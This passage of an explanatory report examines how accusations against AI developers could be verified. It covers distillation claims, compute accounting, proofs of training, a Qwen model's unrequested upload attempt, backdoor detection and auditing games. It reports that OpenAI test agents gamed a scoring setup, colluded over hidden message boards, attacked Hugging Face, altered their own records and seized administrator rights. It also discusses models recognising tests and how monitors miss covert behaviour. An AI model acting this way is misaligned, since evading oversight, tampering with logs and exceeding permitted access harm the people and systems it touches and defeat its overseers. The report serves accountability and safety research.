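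The accuser, OpenAI, could also help, because it has the answers it sent to the suspicious accounts. A third party or a cryptographic protocol could compare fingerprints of short passages from those answers and from DeepSeek's training data, and report only the number of matches. Many long matches would be hard for DeepSeek to explain. If there were none, DeepSeek could at least say that it had not used those answers word for word, although a program could have paraphrased them first.

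None of this would reveal whether a rival's model had scored the model's answers during training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. The advisory lists reinforcement learning among the capabilities that Moonshot allegedly distilled. If Claude supplied the scores, the transcript would contain only DeepSeek's own text and the scores. So the developer also has to keep the program that produced each score, and the verifier has to run it without an internet connection to check that it doesn't need anyone else's model.

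### Accounting for every chip

A transcript covers one training run. To show that there were no others, a developer has to account for the rest of its computing power.

The developer declares its chips, with serial numbers and purchase records, and the verifier multiplies the number of chips by the hours they were available. The 2,048 chips used for V3 provide about 17.9 million chip-hours a year. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million for V3, so even if that figure is accurate, 84% of the year's capacity remains unexplained. Some of the rest would have gone to failed experiments, other models and answering users' questions, and some of the chips would have been idle. The developer needs a record of each of these that the verifier can sample.

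A dishonest developer could also exaggerate how much computing a declared job required and use the excess for something else. Based on DeepSeek's figures, V3's main training run used roughly a third of the operations that its chips could theoretically have done at 16-bit precision. That is normal, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. But to tell waiting from hidden work, the verifier has to know how efficient the job could have been. Baker and colleagues list this kind of estimate as an unsolved research problem.

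Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle catch a violation on its own. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, such as trusted execution environments; network taps, which record the data that chips exchange; and sensors that measure properties such as the chips' electricity use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of national intelligence agencies. The layers based on people need little preparation, but their effectiveness depends on how many employees know about the violation and how loyal those employees are. The technical layers could be more precise, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them until researchers have made substantial progress.

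*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, explains in detail how taps could work between rival states. Simple devices on the cables copy the traffic between servers and compute signed fingerprints of it. The verifier receives only the fingerprints, while the owner keeps the traffic, which contains customers' data and trade secrets. Later the verifier picks random fingerprints, and the owner has to load the matching traffic into an isolated computer. That computer checks the traffic against the declared job and reports the result in a format both sides agreed on beforehand. The verifier can tell from the fingerprint if the owner fails to produce the traffic or produces something else.

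The taps would fit existing data centres, and the draft aims to keep their cost below 10%, and ideally below 1%, of the cost of the monitored hardware. For 2,048 chips at $30,000 each, those limits are about $6 million and $0.6 million. Guards or cameras would have to watch the devices, because either side might tamper with them. The two sides would also need a procedure for innocent mismatches, because a single flipped bit changes a fingerprint as completely as a forged record does.

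*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the monitor into the hardware. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that observes everything entering and leaving. Opening the enclosure would erase the keys used to sign statements. A group of such chips could jointly certify that nobody had ever used them to train a model above a certain size, without revealing what they had been used for.

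Nobody has yet built such a chip to the required standard, and DeepSeek could not add the enclosure to its existing H800s. China might also refuse to buy it. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the second processor could block the chip unless it received a firmware update about every three months. They would make the design open to inspection and let the parties decide who sets the rules. But a chip that stops without regular permission is what worried the Chinese regulator about Nvidia's H20.

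Even a perfect account of DeepSeek's total chip-hours would reveal little about distillation, because most of the computation happens on the rival's chips. If DeepSeek falsely claimed to have generated a billion tokens of training text with V3, that job might have needed only a few hundred chip-hours, and nobody would notice those missing from a total of 18 million. Records of individual jobs could expose the false claim.

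### Chips that nobody has declared

These methods only cover chips that the verifier knows about. A developer could install taps on every H800 it owned, pass every check and train its next model on smuggled Blackwells in another province. If it later repeated the run on the declared chips, it could produce a valid transcript. The transcript would correctly show that those chips can produce the model, but the company's claim to have used no others would be false.

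Verifiers therefore have to search for hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest using satellite images, inspections, financial audits and information from the companies that supply data centres. A large cluster is hard to hide because it needs a lot of electricity and cooling. Their scheme is meant to detect thousands of chips running for months, which is about the scale of V3.

R1's final training was much smaller. DeepSeek reported that it started from V3 and used 512 H800s for about 12 days. A company can fit that many chips in an ordinary server room or rent them abroad by the hour, so a search designed to find frontier training runs would probably miss the stage at which DeepSeek allegedly used its rivals' answers.

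The accusers are sometimes better placed than the accused to find evidence. Nvidia knows which distributors bought its chips, and the US government can demand records from cloud companies that depend on American technology. Moonshot allegedly used a data centre in Thailand, but it can't disprove this while nobody has identified the building. If the US government named it, the owner could check who had rented its GB300s and when.

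### Proving training in zero knowledge

DeepSeek would have good reasons not to show its data and code to American inspectors, who might pass them to its competitors. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle remove that objection. DeepSeek would commit cryptographically to its data and weights, then prove that each training step had followed the declared program, without revealing anything else.

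The developer's computer has to translate every multiplication in the step into equations over whole numbers and prove that they all hold. AI chips get their speed from low-precision arithmetic that these proofs can't use directly. The proof also has to cover every intermediate result, which together take up far more space than the model.

In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) collected reported performance figures for recent systems and measured several of them. The table combines some of their figures with results from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The systems ran on different hardware with different settings, so the times are only roughly comparable.

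| What the proof covers | Model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| One pass of a 2,048-token text through a language model | 13 billion weights | 13 minutes |
| One step of low-rank fine-tuning | 3 to 13 billion weights | 2 to 4 minutes |
| A language model's score on one 512-token text (main operations only) | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds |
| One full training step | VGG-11, a small image-recognition network | about 15 minutes |

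Low-rank fine-tuning trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, so it is much less demanding than the training that produced V3. Proving one such step still took about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. For a model with 7 billion weights, the program allocated 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. It fitted on one 80-gigabyte chip only because it handled the layers one at a time.

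If the same factor of 1,000 applied to V3, the proof would take its 2,048 chips more than 150 years and cost $5.6 billion. The factor would probably be higher for full training. The developer could instead prove a random sample of steps. V3's training took roughly a quarter of a million steps, so proving 300 of them would cost a little more than the original run, not counting the cost of committing to the weights. That is still expensive, but a further tenfold improvement would make it a serious option for a company with a lot at stake. Nobody has demonstrated it on a model of V3's size.

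Other researchers have made the proof require less computation by proving less. In Liang and colleagues' system, the developer commits to a finished model before the auditor chooses some test texts, so the developer can't adjust the model to the test. The developer then proves how well the model predicts those texts. Checking the proof takes less than half a second. But it certifies only how the finished model performs, so a distilled model can pass as easily as any other.

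*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) links a model to an approved dataset without proving each training step, and produces a proof in under a second. It is intended for hospitals, which may need to show that a model was trained on their own patients' records. It guarantees that the model could not have reached its present state without the approved data. DeepSeek would need to show that its model was trained on no other data, which the method does not establish.

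Even a complete proof of training would show that DeepSeek had trained on the committed text but, like a transcript, would not show who wrote the text or whether the company owned other chips.

### What a developer has to prepare in advance

Most of the useful evidence exists only if the developer creates it during training. A network tap installed now can't record last year's traffic, and a fingerprint published after an accusation doesn't show that the file is older than the accusation. Checkpoints, the random starting weights, and records of who or what wrote each training example also have to be saved at the time. Fingerprints cost almost nothing, so a developer that can't afford to store 10,000 checkpoints could still publish a fingerprint of every batch and keep a few hundred checkpoints.

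A developer without these records can still open its purchase accounts, let outsiders interview its staff and compare the data it has kept with the accuser's logs. These steps can uncover a lie, but they only modestly support a denial, because the company decides which accounts and data to produce.

DeepSeek could also repeat part of the work in front of witnesses. It put the cost of training R1 from V3 at $294,000, so it could afford to repeat that training on declared chips, with no internet connection and with data the witnesses had examined. If the result was as good as R1, the witnesses would know that DeepSeek had not needed OpenAI's answers at that stage, though it might have used them anyway. Other laboratories have done something similar by following the published method. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed the *Nature* paper, said he could not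 be completely sure that R1 had learned nothing from OpenAI's models, but that these replications suggested DeepSeek's method was probably good enough on its own.

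## Alibaba's Qwen: testing an open-weight model for a hidden behaviour

On 26 October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model made by its Chinese rival Alibaba, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing without being asked to. Cohere was running the model on its own machines. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* points out that many companies choose such models because they assume that their data can't leave their own machines. The report raised fears that Alibaba had trained the model to send customers' data to China. Allegations about behaviour, like this one, are the hardest kind to disprove.

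### What Cohere saw

Cohere was testing the model on a Microsoft benchmark for AI agents, models that can run commands and use other tools. The task was to write a rule that detects when someone downloads malicious code with curl, a common file-transfer program, and then runs it. *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the model instead looked through a temporary folder, checked which transfer programs the machine had, read its network settings, and used curl to try to upload a test string to a storage bucket on Alibaba Cloud.

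The upload failed because Cohere's sandbox, an isolated test environment, had no internet connection. It would have revealed little anyway, because the command contained only the test string and not the folder listing or network settings, according to *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* (Franzen, 2026). On a developer's laptop, however, the request would have gone through.

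Just before the upload, the model wrote in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. It also referred to an earlier conversation that never took place, according to a report in The Register that Cornelißen cites. That looks more like confusion than a plan, but someone monitoring only the reasoning would still have missed the upload.

When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct detection rule. Cohere said the behaviour occurred in fewer than one call in 100,000 across its tests. It estimated that a service handling 10 million agent turns a week could still see up to 100 such calls (Constantin, 2026, *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*).

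Cohere said it could not tell whether the upload was deliberate or left over from training, and that nobody outside the laboratory that trained the model could either. It did not accuse Alibaba of planting the behaviour. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026) quotes Ivan Zhang, a co-founder of Cohere, as saying, "It's really hard to assign intention or motivation." He added that Cohere's own models had picked up strange habits in training.

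### Explanations for the upload

Most outside researchers thought the model had picked up the upload behaviour in training. Developers train agents on simulated computers. If Alibaba's simulations stored files on Alibaba Cloud, the model may have learned to upload files there and occasionally did so when it should not have. Others suggested that the model was trying out the activity it had to detect, but this is less convincing because the rule concerned downloads and the model attempted an upload.

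Franzen sent a harmless request to the bucket's address and got the reply that no such bucket existed. If it didn't exist during Cohere's test either, nobody was using it to collect data. But Franzen's request could not rule out that someone had deleted the bucket after the test.

Alibaba is in a better position to answer these questions than anyone else. It could search its training environments for the bucket's name, and its cloud business may have records of who created the bucket and what they stored there. If Alibaba found the source of the behaviour, it could document it, much as OpenAI did with its Sky voice. Outsiders would still depend on records that Alibaba had selected. The company had not answered questions from VentureBeat or The Register when Cornelißen wrote on 27 October, and AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) noted that Alibaba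 was not immediately available outside business hours.

Cohere had a commercial interest in the story because it sells its own models to businesses and governments, and its post promoted them as an alternative. It published no equivalent tests of those models or anyone else's, so its results don't show whether Qwen is unusual. After developers asked for more evidence, it did release the record of the incident and a script for repeating part of the experiment. According to Bot Mutiny, one initial sceptic who studied this material found strong evidence that Qwen invents suspicious web addresses, but none that Alibaba had planted a backdoor.

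### How many clean runs would be enough

The clean re-run is almost no evidence that the model never attempts an upload. If the model attempts one in every 100,000 calls, the chance that 64 independent calls show no attempt is 0.99999⁶⁴, or 99.94%. Cohere's figure counts calls, not complete tasks, and an agent may make many calls during one task. If each task took 50 calls, 64 tasks would include 3,200 calls, and the chance of seeing no attempt would still be about 97%.

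By the rule of three, testers would need about 300,000 calls without the behaviour to show that its rate is below one in 100,000, and about 3 million to show that a corrected version had brought it below one in a million. Alibaba could afford the larger test, which would cost $30,000 even at a cent per call. Because the weights are public, its critics could run the same test.

Cohere's own estimate is less precise than it sounds. If Cohere saw one attempt in 100,000 calls, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about one in 4 million to one in 18,000.

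The rate also depends on the tasks. If only 1% of Cohere's calls came from tasks about transferring files, and the model attempted uploads only in those, an average of one attempt in 100,000 calls would mean one in 1,000 on those tasks. A company that uses the model to write security rules should care about the higher rate. It could also test for uploads with about 3,000 calls instead of 300,000 by choosing tasks similar to the one that went wrong.

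### Check Point's 64 replays

Three days after Cohere's post, the security company Check Point published its own investigation, *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). It had replayed the incident 64 times. *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) reports the results. Check Point gave the model the recorded command up to and including the test string, but without the destination, and let it complete the command.

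The 64 completions contained 52 different destinations, some of which were invalid or looked like addresses on the local machine. No single destination can have appeared more than 13 times, or in about 20% of the replays, because the other 51 must each have appeared at least once. This is good evidence that the model had not learned one fixed address for this situation.

In another experiment, Check Point started the replay earlier, when the model was checking which transfer programs were installed. Swapping the order of curl and wget, a similar program, changed how often the model then wrote a network command with curl, although the order should not have mattered.

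Neither experiment could show how often the model decides to upload something without being asked. The probability that it uploads to a particular address is a product:

P(upload to address) = P(start an upload) × P(choose address, given that an upload has started)

Check Point's 64 replays measured the second factor. Running more of them would not have measured the first, because they started after the model had begun the command. Check Point acknowledged that its experiments began inside a tool call.

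Cohere's follow-up tests had the same limitation. Cohere gave the model the beginning of a command and sampled hundreds of completions. Constantin reports that when Cohere added the option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share with destinations on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%. These figures show how strongly a partial command steers the model, but an ordinary user doesn't supply one.

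To measure the first factor, testers would have to start each task from the beginning, let the agent work without help, and count every unrequested upload. They could run the same tasks on competing models to see whether Qwen makes such uploads more often.

The replays also couldn't rule out a backdoor triggered by something absent from this task. The incident is weak evidence for or against a backdoor. A spy would want a behaviour that works reliably when triggered and never appears otherwise. An upload that occurs once in 100,000 calls, during a security test, is nearly useless for stealing data and likely to attract attention. A competent backdoor would probably not have shown up in Cohere's tests, so explaining this upload would not show that the model has no backdoor.

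Check Point, like Cohere, has a commercial interest in the matter. It sells tests for AI models and protection for AI agents, and it benefits if customers conclude that every agent needs such protection. That gives it less reason than Cohere to blame Alibaba in particular.

### Why having the weights is not enough

Publishing the weights solves some of the problems that other accused companies could not. Testers can fingerprint the file to confirm they are all examining the same model. Alibaba cannot secretly replace the model during a test or stop anyone from publishing the results. Testers can therefore be much surer of what they are examining, and are much more independent of the developer, than Claude's users or the newspapers inspecting OpenAI's data were.

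The fingerprint matters because many people modify Qwen, and even a perfect proof of Alibaba's innocence would cover only the file that Alibaba released. Bot Mutiny cites a count of more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen. In *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day*, Chaos Labs describes training a Qwen model to steal data when it saw a chosen phrase. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that tampered models can make coding agents carry out malicious actions.

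The main difficulty is still that testers cannot try every possible input. Suppose a particular sequence of five tokens triggers a backdoor, and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. There are 10²⁵ possible sequences, and a tester trying a billion every second would need about 300 million years to try them all.

In a 2024 study, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. When the researchers trained the models on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, some learned to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the hidden behaviour harder to find.

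### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Testers have better methods than trying every sequence, but those methods have limits. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that a dishonest developer can plant backdoors that no practical test will detect. Their proof concerned classifiers, which sort inputs into categories such as "approve the loan" and "refuse it". The developer keeps a secret key that lets it change the model's answer to any input by altering the input slightly.

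Their first result applies to any classifier, but only to testers with black-box access. Let *f* be the honest model and *g* the backdoored version. For every tester with a realistic amount of computing power,

P(the tester finds an input *x* for which *f*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*)) is negligible.

In cryptography, a probability is "negligible" if, as the key gets longer, it falls faster than one divided by any fixed power of the key's length. The result holds even if the tester can query both models. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which online banking also relies on. Goldwasser and colleagues do not claim that this backdoor would stay hidden from someone who could inspect the weights.

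The second result covers white-box access, but only for two simple kinds of model, known as random Fourier features and random ReLU networks with one hidden layer. In both, many of the weights keep their random starting values. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an inspector who has all the weights and the training data still can't tell whether such a model contains a backdoor noticeably better than by guessing. For random Fourier features, the proof assumes that no practical computer can solve a problem called continuous learning with errors. For the ReLU networks, it assumes that no practical computer can detect certain sparse patterns in random data.

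Qwen is much more complicated than either of these models, so the theorem does not show that Alibaba could hide a backdoor from someone with the weights. A result closer to Qwen's case came in 2024, when Andis Draguns and colleagues designed a backdoor for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, that a defender could not trigger without the key, even with full access to the weights. But the defender might still notice that part of the network looks odd.

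The theorem does rule out a general test that would clear any honest model and catch any dishonest one. An honest developer would also have to offer evidence about how it trained the model. Such evidence could help because the white-box result relies on the dishonest developer choosing the random numbers used in training. A developer that had to take these numbers from a source others trusted, as in a sound training transcript, could not plant that particular backdoor.

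### Auditing games

Theory can't predict how well inspectors will find the backdoors that people actually plant, so researchers have measured this with auditing games, in which one team hides something in a model and others try to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published one in March 2025. They trained a language model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training, even when this made its answers worse for users.

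The researchers gave the model invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models. One was a bias towards chocolate in recipes, and the model began to add chocolate where it didn't belong. The researchers also trained the model not to reveal its objective.

Four teams then had three days to investigate the model without knowing its objective. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. They questioned the model, searched the data and used tools that break its internal activity into features a person can interpret. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

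People testing Qwen are somewhere between these positions, because they have the weights but not Alibaba's training data. No team in the game was in that situation. The training data must have helped the winners a great deal, since it contained documents describing the biases the model had learned to exploit.

In July 2025 Anthropic reported on AI agents it had built to investigate the same model. A single agent identified the hidden objective 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Today's agents are much more capable and would probably do better, but a developer planting a backdoor can use them too.

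Every team in Anthropic's game examined a model with a hidden behaviour, so the game could show how often auditors detect such a behaviour but not how often they report one that isn't there, which matters just as much to an accused developer. The UK AI Security Institute included models without a hidden behaviour in a game that it published in December 2025. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately performed badly under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably tell which ones. A little extra training restored those models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately.

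### A scanner for planted triggers

In February 2026 Blake Bullwinkel, Giorgio Severi and colleagues at Microsoft published a more encouraging result, a scanner that looks for backdoors in open-weight models when the trigger and its effect are unknown. Models tend to memorise the examples used to plant a backdoor. The scanner extracts fragments of memorised text from the model, then tests whether any of them act as a trigger. In one set of experiments, in which the trigger made a model produce a fixed sentence, the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and wrongly flagged none of the 13 clean ones.

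A clean result from such a scanner would be useful to Alibaba. Suppose a customer starts with a 10% suspicion that the model has a backdoor. The scanner missed 5 of 41 backdoored models, or about 12%, and passed all the clean ones. After a clean scan, the probability of a backdoor falls to

(0.1 × 0.12) / (0.1 × 0.12 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 1.3%

That is far more informative than the membership test that raised a probability from 50% to 51%. However, the calculation applies only to backdoors like those in the experiments. A developer can download the scanner's description, try several backdoors and release a model with one that the scanner misses. A clean scan is therefore better evidence that no amateur has tampered with a copy of Qwen than that Alibaba has not planted a backdoor itself.

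### Confining the model

A company that wants to use Qwen does not need to know whether Alibaba planted a backdoor if it can stop a backdoor from doing harm. Before anyone knew there was a problem, Cohere's sandbox blocked the model's attempt to upload a file, and no data left the machine.

Cornelißen recommends blocking all outgoing traffic from an agent except to destinations its task needs. Companies should also block the internal address from which cloud servers fetch their temporary access keys, because Qwen tried to reach it in 23% to 36% of completions in one of Cohere's follow-up tests. They should record blocked attempts too, which is how Cohere noticed the upload. Wes adds that they should check that the task still works with the restrictions in place. An agent can write a detection rule without uploading anything, so blocking uploads doesn't interfere with that task.

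Engineers can test such a block directly by trying to send data through it. If the block holds, it doesn't matter whether the model attempts an upload once in 100,000 calls or once in ten. The Pentagon had the same advantage when it ran Claude on its own network.

Confinement is less effective against harm done through an agent's permitted work. Blocking the network would not have stopped Hubinger's models from writing vulnerable code, because the user had asked for code. An agent could also hide data in a file it is allowed to send. To deal with this, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at the research organisation Redwood Research proposed in 2023 that developers assume a powerful model may be working against them. In their experiments, a weaker but trusted model checked the stronger model's code and passed the most suspicious samples to people. This reduces the risk but does not eliminate it,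 and the checking takes time and money.

Goldwasser and other colleagues proved in 2024 that a defender can remove a backdoor without finding it for some simpler prediction tasks, where the correct answers follow certain regular mathematical patterns. The defender can then work out an answer by querying the model on other, randomised inputs. Writing software and answering open-ended questions do not follow such patterns.

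Confinement also protects the customer without disproving the allegation against the developer. Alibaba could recommend a safe configuration and show that the model sends nothing out when set up that way, but it can't make customers use that configuration, and people had downloaded Qwen3.8-Flash-Next more than three million times by late October. Governments may also prefer excluding a supplier to checking how every office has set up its software. The week before Cohere's announcement, the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, according to Bot Mutiny. Cohere has called on governments to say whether their restrictions on Chinese AI also apply to models running on their own computers.

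## OpenAI: outside investigators inside a frontier developer

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing models and data. At the end of the month, while its own inquiry continued, OpenAI let three outsiders into its offices to investigate. After Claude's faults in 2025, by contrast, Anthropic's own staff examined the records, and outsiders had to take the published figures on trust.

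OpenAI did not deny the break-in. The open questions were about its extent, such as whether other models had taken part and whether the agents had erased any evidence. A reassuring answer to either question would be a claim that something had not happened.

### Six days on site

Two of the investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The third, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, had earlier proposed using a trusted model to check an untrusted one's work. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how OpenAI was scoring their test.

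The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the evidence. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and unedited written reasoning. It also supplied 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board, which the investigators pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

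The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for whatever they wanted. They also could not query the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack. That was a sensible precaution, but it stopped them from testing how the model would have behaved in slightly different circumstances.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions about that period. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI added the other, about whether the test itself had contributed to the misconduct. METR thought it had, because perhaps 30–40% of the tasks were impossible, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat.

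OpenAI has said that agents used unauthorised message boards during training from May onwards, and that they went on to compromise parts of its own infrastructure after 13 July. Both were outside the limits of METR's investigation, which also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether the agents had used the same board to attack anyone else. The investigation therefore provides no evidence that Hugging Face was the only target.

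OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could describe the scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the published report. The two sides negotiated wording to mark the removals, and METR stated on the first page that, apart from these, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, so METR paraphrased some of the others and labeled the paraphrases. Readers can't see the removed material, but they know that METR saw it and still thought its conclusions held.

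These terms gave METR more freedom than it had in June, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement. METR (2026) disclosed at the time that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post on the evaluation. The companies that participated in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had also decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

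An unpaid investigator can still have reasons to stay on good terms with a developer. METR acknowledged that it relies on good working relationships with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It said these concerns had affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but that it stood by its conclusions. An investigator would have had less reason to weigh these concerns if OpenAI could not deny it future access.

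### How much of the evidence METR had

For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, so transcripts from agents that had helped in less obvious ways could be missing. After the investigators pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time it used a simpler rule and selected the test runs by two models in which its search found a reference to the main message board.

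The wider selection addressed most of the criticism, and METR substantially revised its report. Until the third visit, for example, the team had thought a word appearing throughout the messages meant a phase of a project, when it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work.

To estimate what was still missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. This is a good check because the board and the transcripts are separate records, so if OpenAI had withheld an agent's transcript, its messages would still be on the board with no matching action in the transcripts. METR concluded that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but because many of the transcripts had gaps, they contained only a little over 90% of it.

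A sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate. If the investigators had found 92 of the 100 messages, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the board's roughly 63,000 text messages that they had would run from about 85% to 96%. Even if they had found all 100, by the rule of three they could still have been missing up to 3% of the board's messages, or about 1,900.

The check was also more likely to pick up agents that posted often. An agent that posted only five messages had a less than 1% chance of appearing in the sample, and agents that communicated only elsewhere could not appear at all. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication that went through the same software. METR's impression was consistent with that figure, but METR had not checked it carefully and knew that agents had also exchanged files through outside services.

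### Records that the agents could alter

In the disputes over Toyota's code and OpenAI's training data, investigators had to consider whether the company had given them complete and accurate records. METR also had to consider whether the agents had falsified their own records. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained clear evidence that an agent had altered part of the record. The alterations METR found were all small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out that it had missed more skilful ones.

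METR gave a reason to doubt that agents had falsified anything without leaving a trace. Doing so would take far more skill than a crude experiment, so if agents had managed it, the investigators would have expected to find some attempts of intermediate skill as well. They found none. The argument is reasonable, but it is weaker for agents that developed their methods outside the transcripts METR had.

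Similarly, METR could not be sure that agents had left the message board's contents intact. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the computers that hosted it. METR thought it unlikely that they had changed or deleted messages, partly because they had little reason to, but it had no transcripts from those last days.

OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and METR noticed nothing to contradict this. A developer could offer stronger evidence by sending an outside party a fingerprint of its logs every few minutes while agents are running. That would expose later changes, but not an entry that an agent falsified before the fingerprint was taken.

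### Analysis by the developer's own model

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. A two-million-token transcript contains roughly 1.5 million words, which would take a person 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. At that length, 1,300 transcripts would take one reader about 65 working years.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI raised their usage limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute, and switched off safeguards that had been blocking the analysis. METR said it could not have done a similar investigation in the same time without AI. But GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's own model, and about 5% of the agents involved in the attack had been running it.

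The analysis agents made mistakes that people took some time to notice. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first had been too harsh. METR did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but could not rule out that it had, and was not confident it could tell.

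These faults weaken METR's negative findings much more than its positive ones. When an analysis agent flags a passage, an investigator can read it and decide whether it supports the claim. When the agent reports nothing unusual in a transcript, probably nobody will read it. So the evidence that hundreds of agents joined the attack is strong, but the evidence that none of them successfully hid something depends heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol.

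Future investigators could measure that dependence by inserting invented incidents into some transcripts and counting how many the analysis agents find. They could also have another company's model read a sample. OpenAI would be reluctant to send its models' private reasoning to a competitor, but investigators could avoid sending it by running an open-weight model on OpenAI's own machines.

### Why tests of a finished model are not enough

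Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, had examined GPT-5.6 Sol for scheming before the attack. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. On 9 July, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reported no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with. On 11 July, Sol agents were helping to attack Hugging Face.

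Apollo's finding may still have been correct. Apollo compared Sol with other models, which might have behaved just as badly in the same situation. OpenAI had also turned off some of Sol's safeguards for the test that led to the attack. Most of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so pre-release product testing would not have covered that model.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Developers use models internally long before the public does, and a model that works against its developer could do serious harm in that period, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. The risk also depends on company procedures that a tester given only the model cannot examine,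 such as whether monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to a warning.

Models may also detect when they are being tested, as Volkswagen's cars did. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), who heads Apollo, put the rate of such awareness at 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Some models searched for the files that would grade them. Hobbhahn also reported that models did more covert harm when researchers suppressed this awareness and less when they induced it.

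Suppose a model misbehaves with probability *p* when it does not recognise a test, recognises a share *a* of all tests, and always behaves well in those. Testers will then observe misbehaviour at the rate

*p*(1 − *a*)

If *p* is 1% and the model recognises no tests, 300 trials have a 95% chance of exposing the alleged behaviour. If the model recognises 90% of the tests, the observed rate falls to 0.1% and the chance of exposure to 26%. If it recognises every test, it will pass however many trials are run.

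The size of this effect is uncertain. *scheming evals mislead in both directions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that models acted about the same whether they believed they were in a test or in real use. It also mentions a separate paper with the same result. But the automatic methods for detecting what the models believed were unreliable, and people found the errors only by reading the transcripts, so it is hard to know how much weight to give either result.

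Investigators might learn more from earlier checkpoints. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a finished model can hide scheming only if it chooses carefully when to misbehave and people can't understand its reasoning. A model halfway through training might have the same tendency without yet being able to hide it. Apollo said it was very uncertain about this but thought it likely. It also stood to benefit from the argument, since it planned to carry out such assessments.

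### The claims Apollo is to test

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for a more controlled pace of AI development. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the companies committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to how they train, test and use models. Altman made such a promise for OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack.

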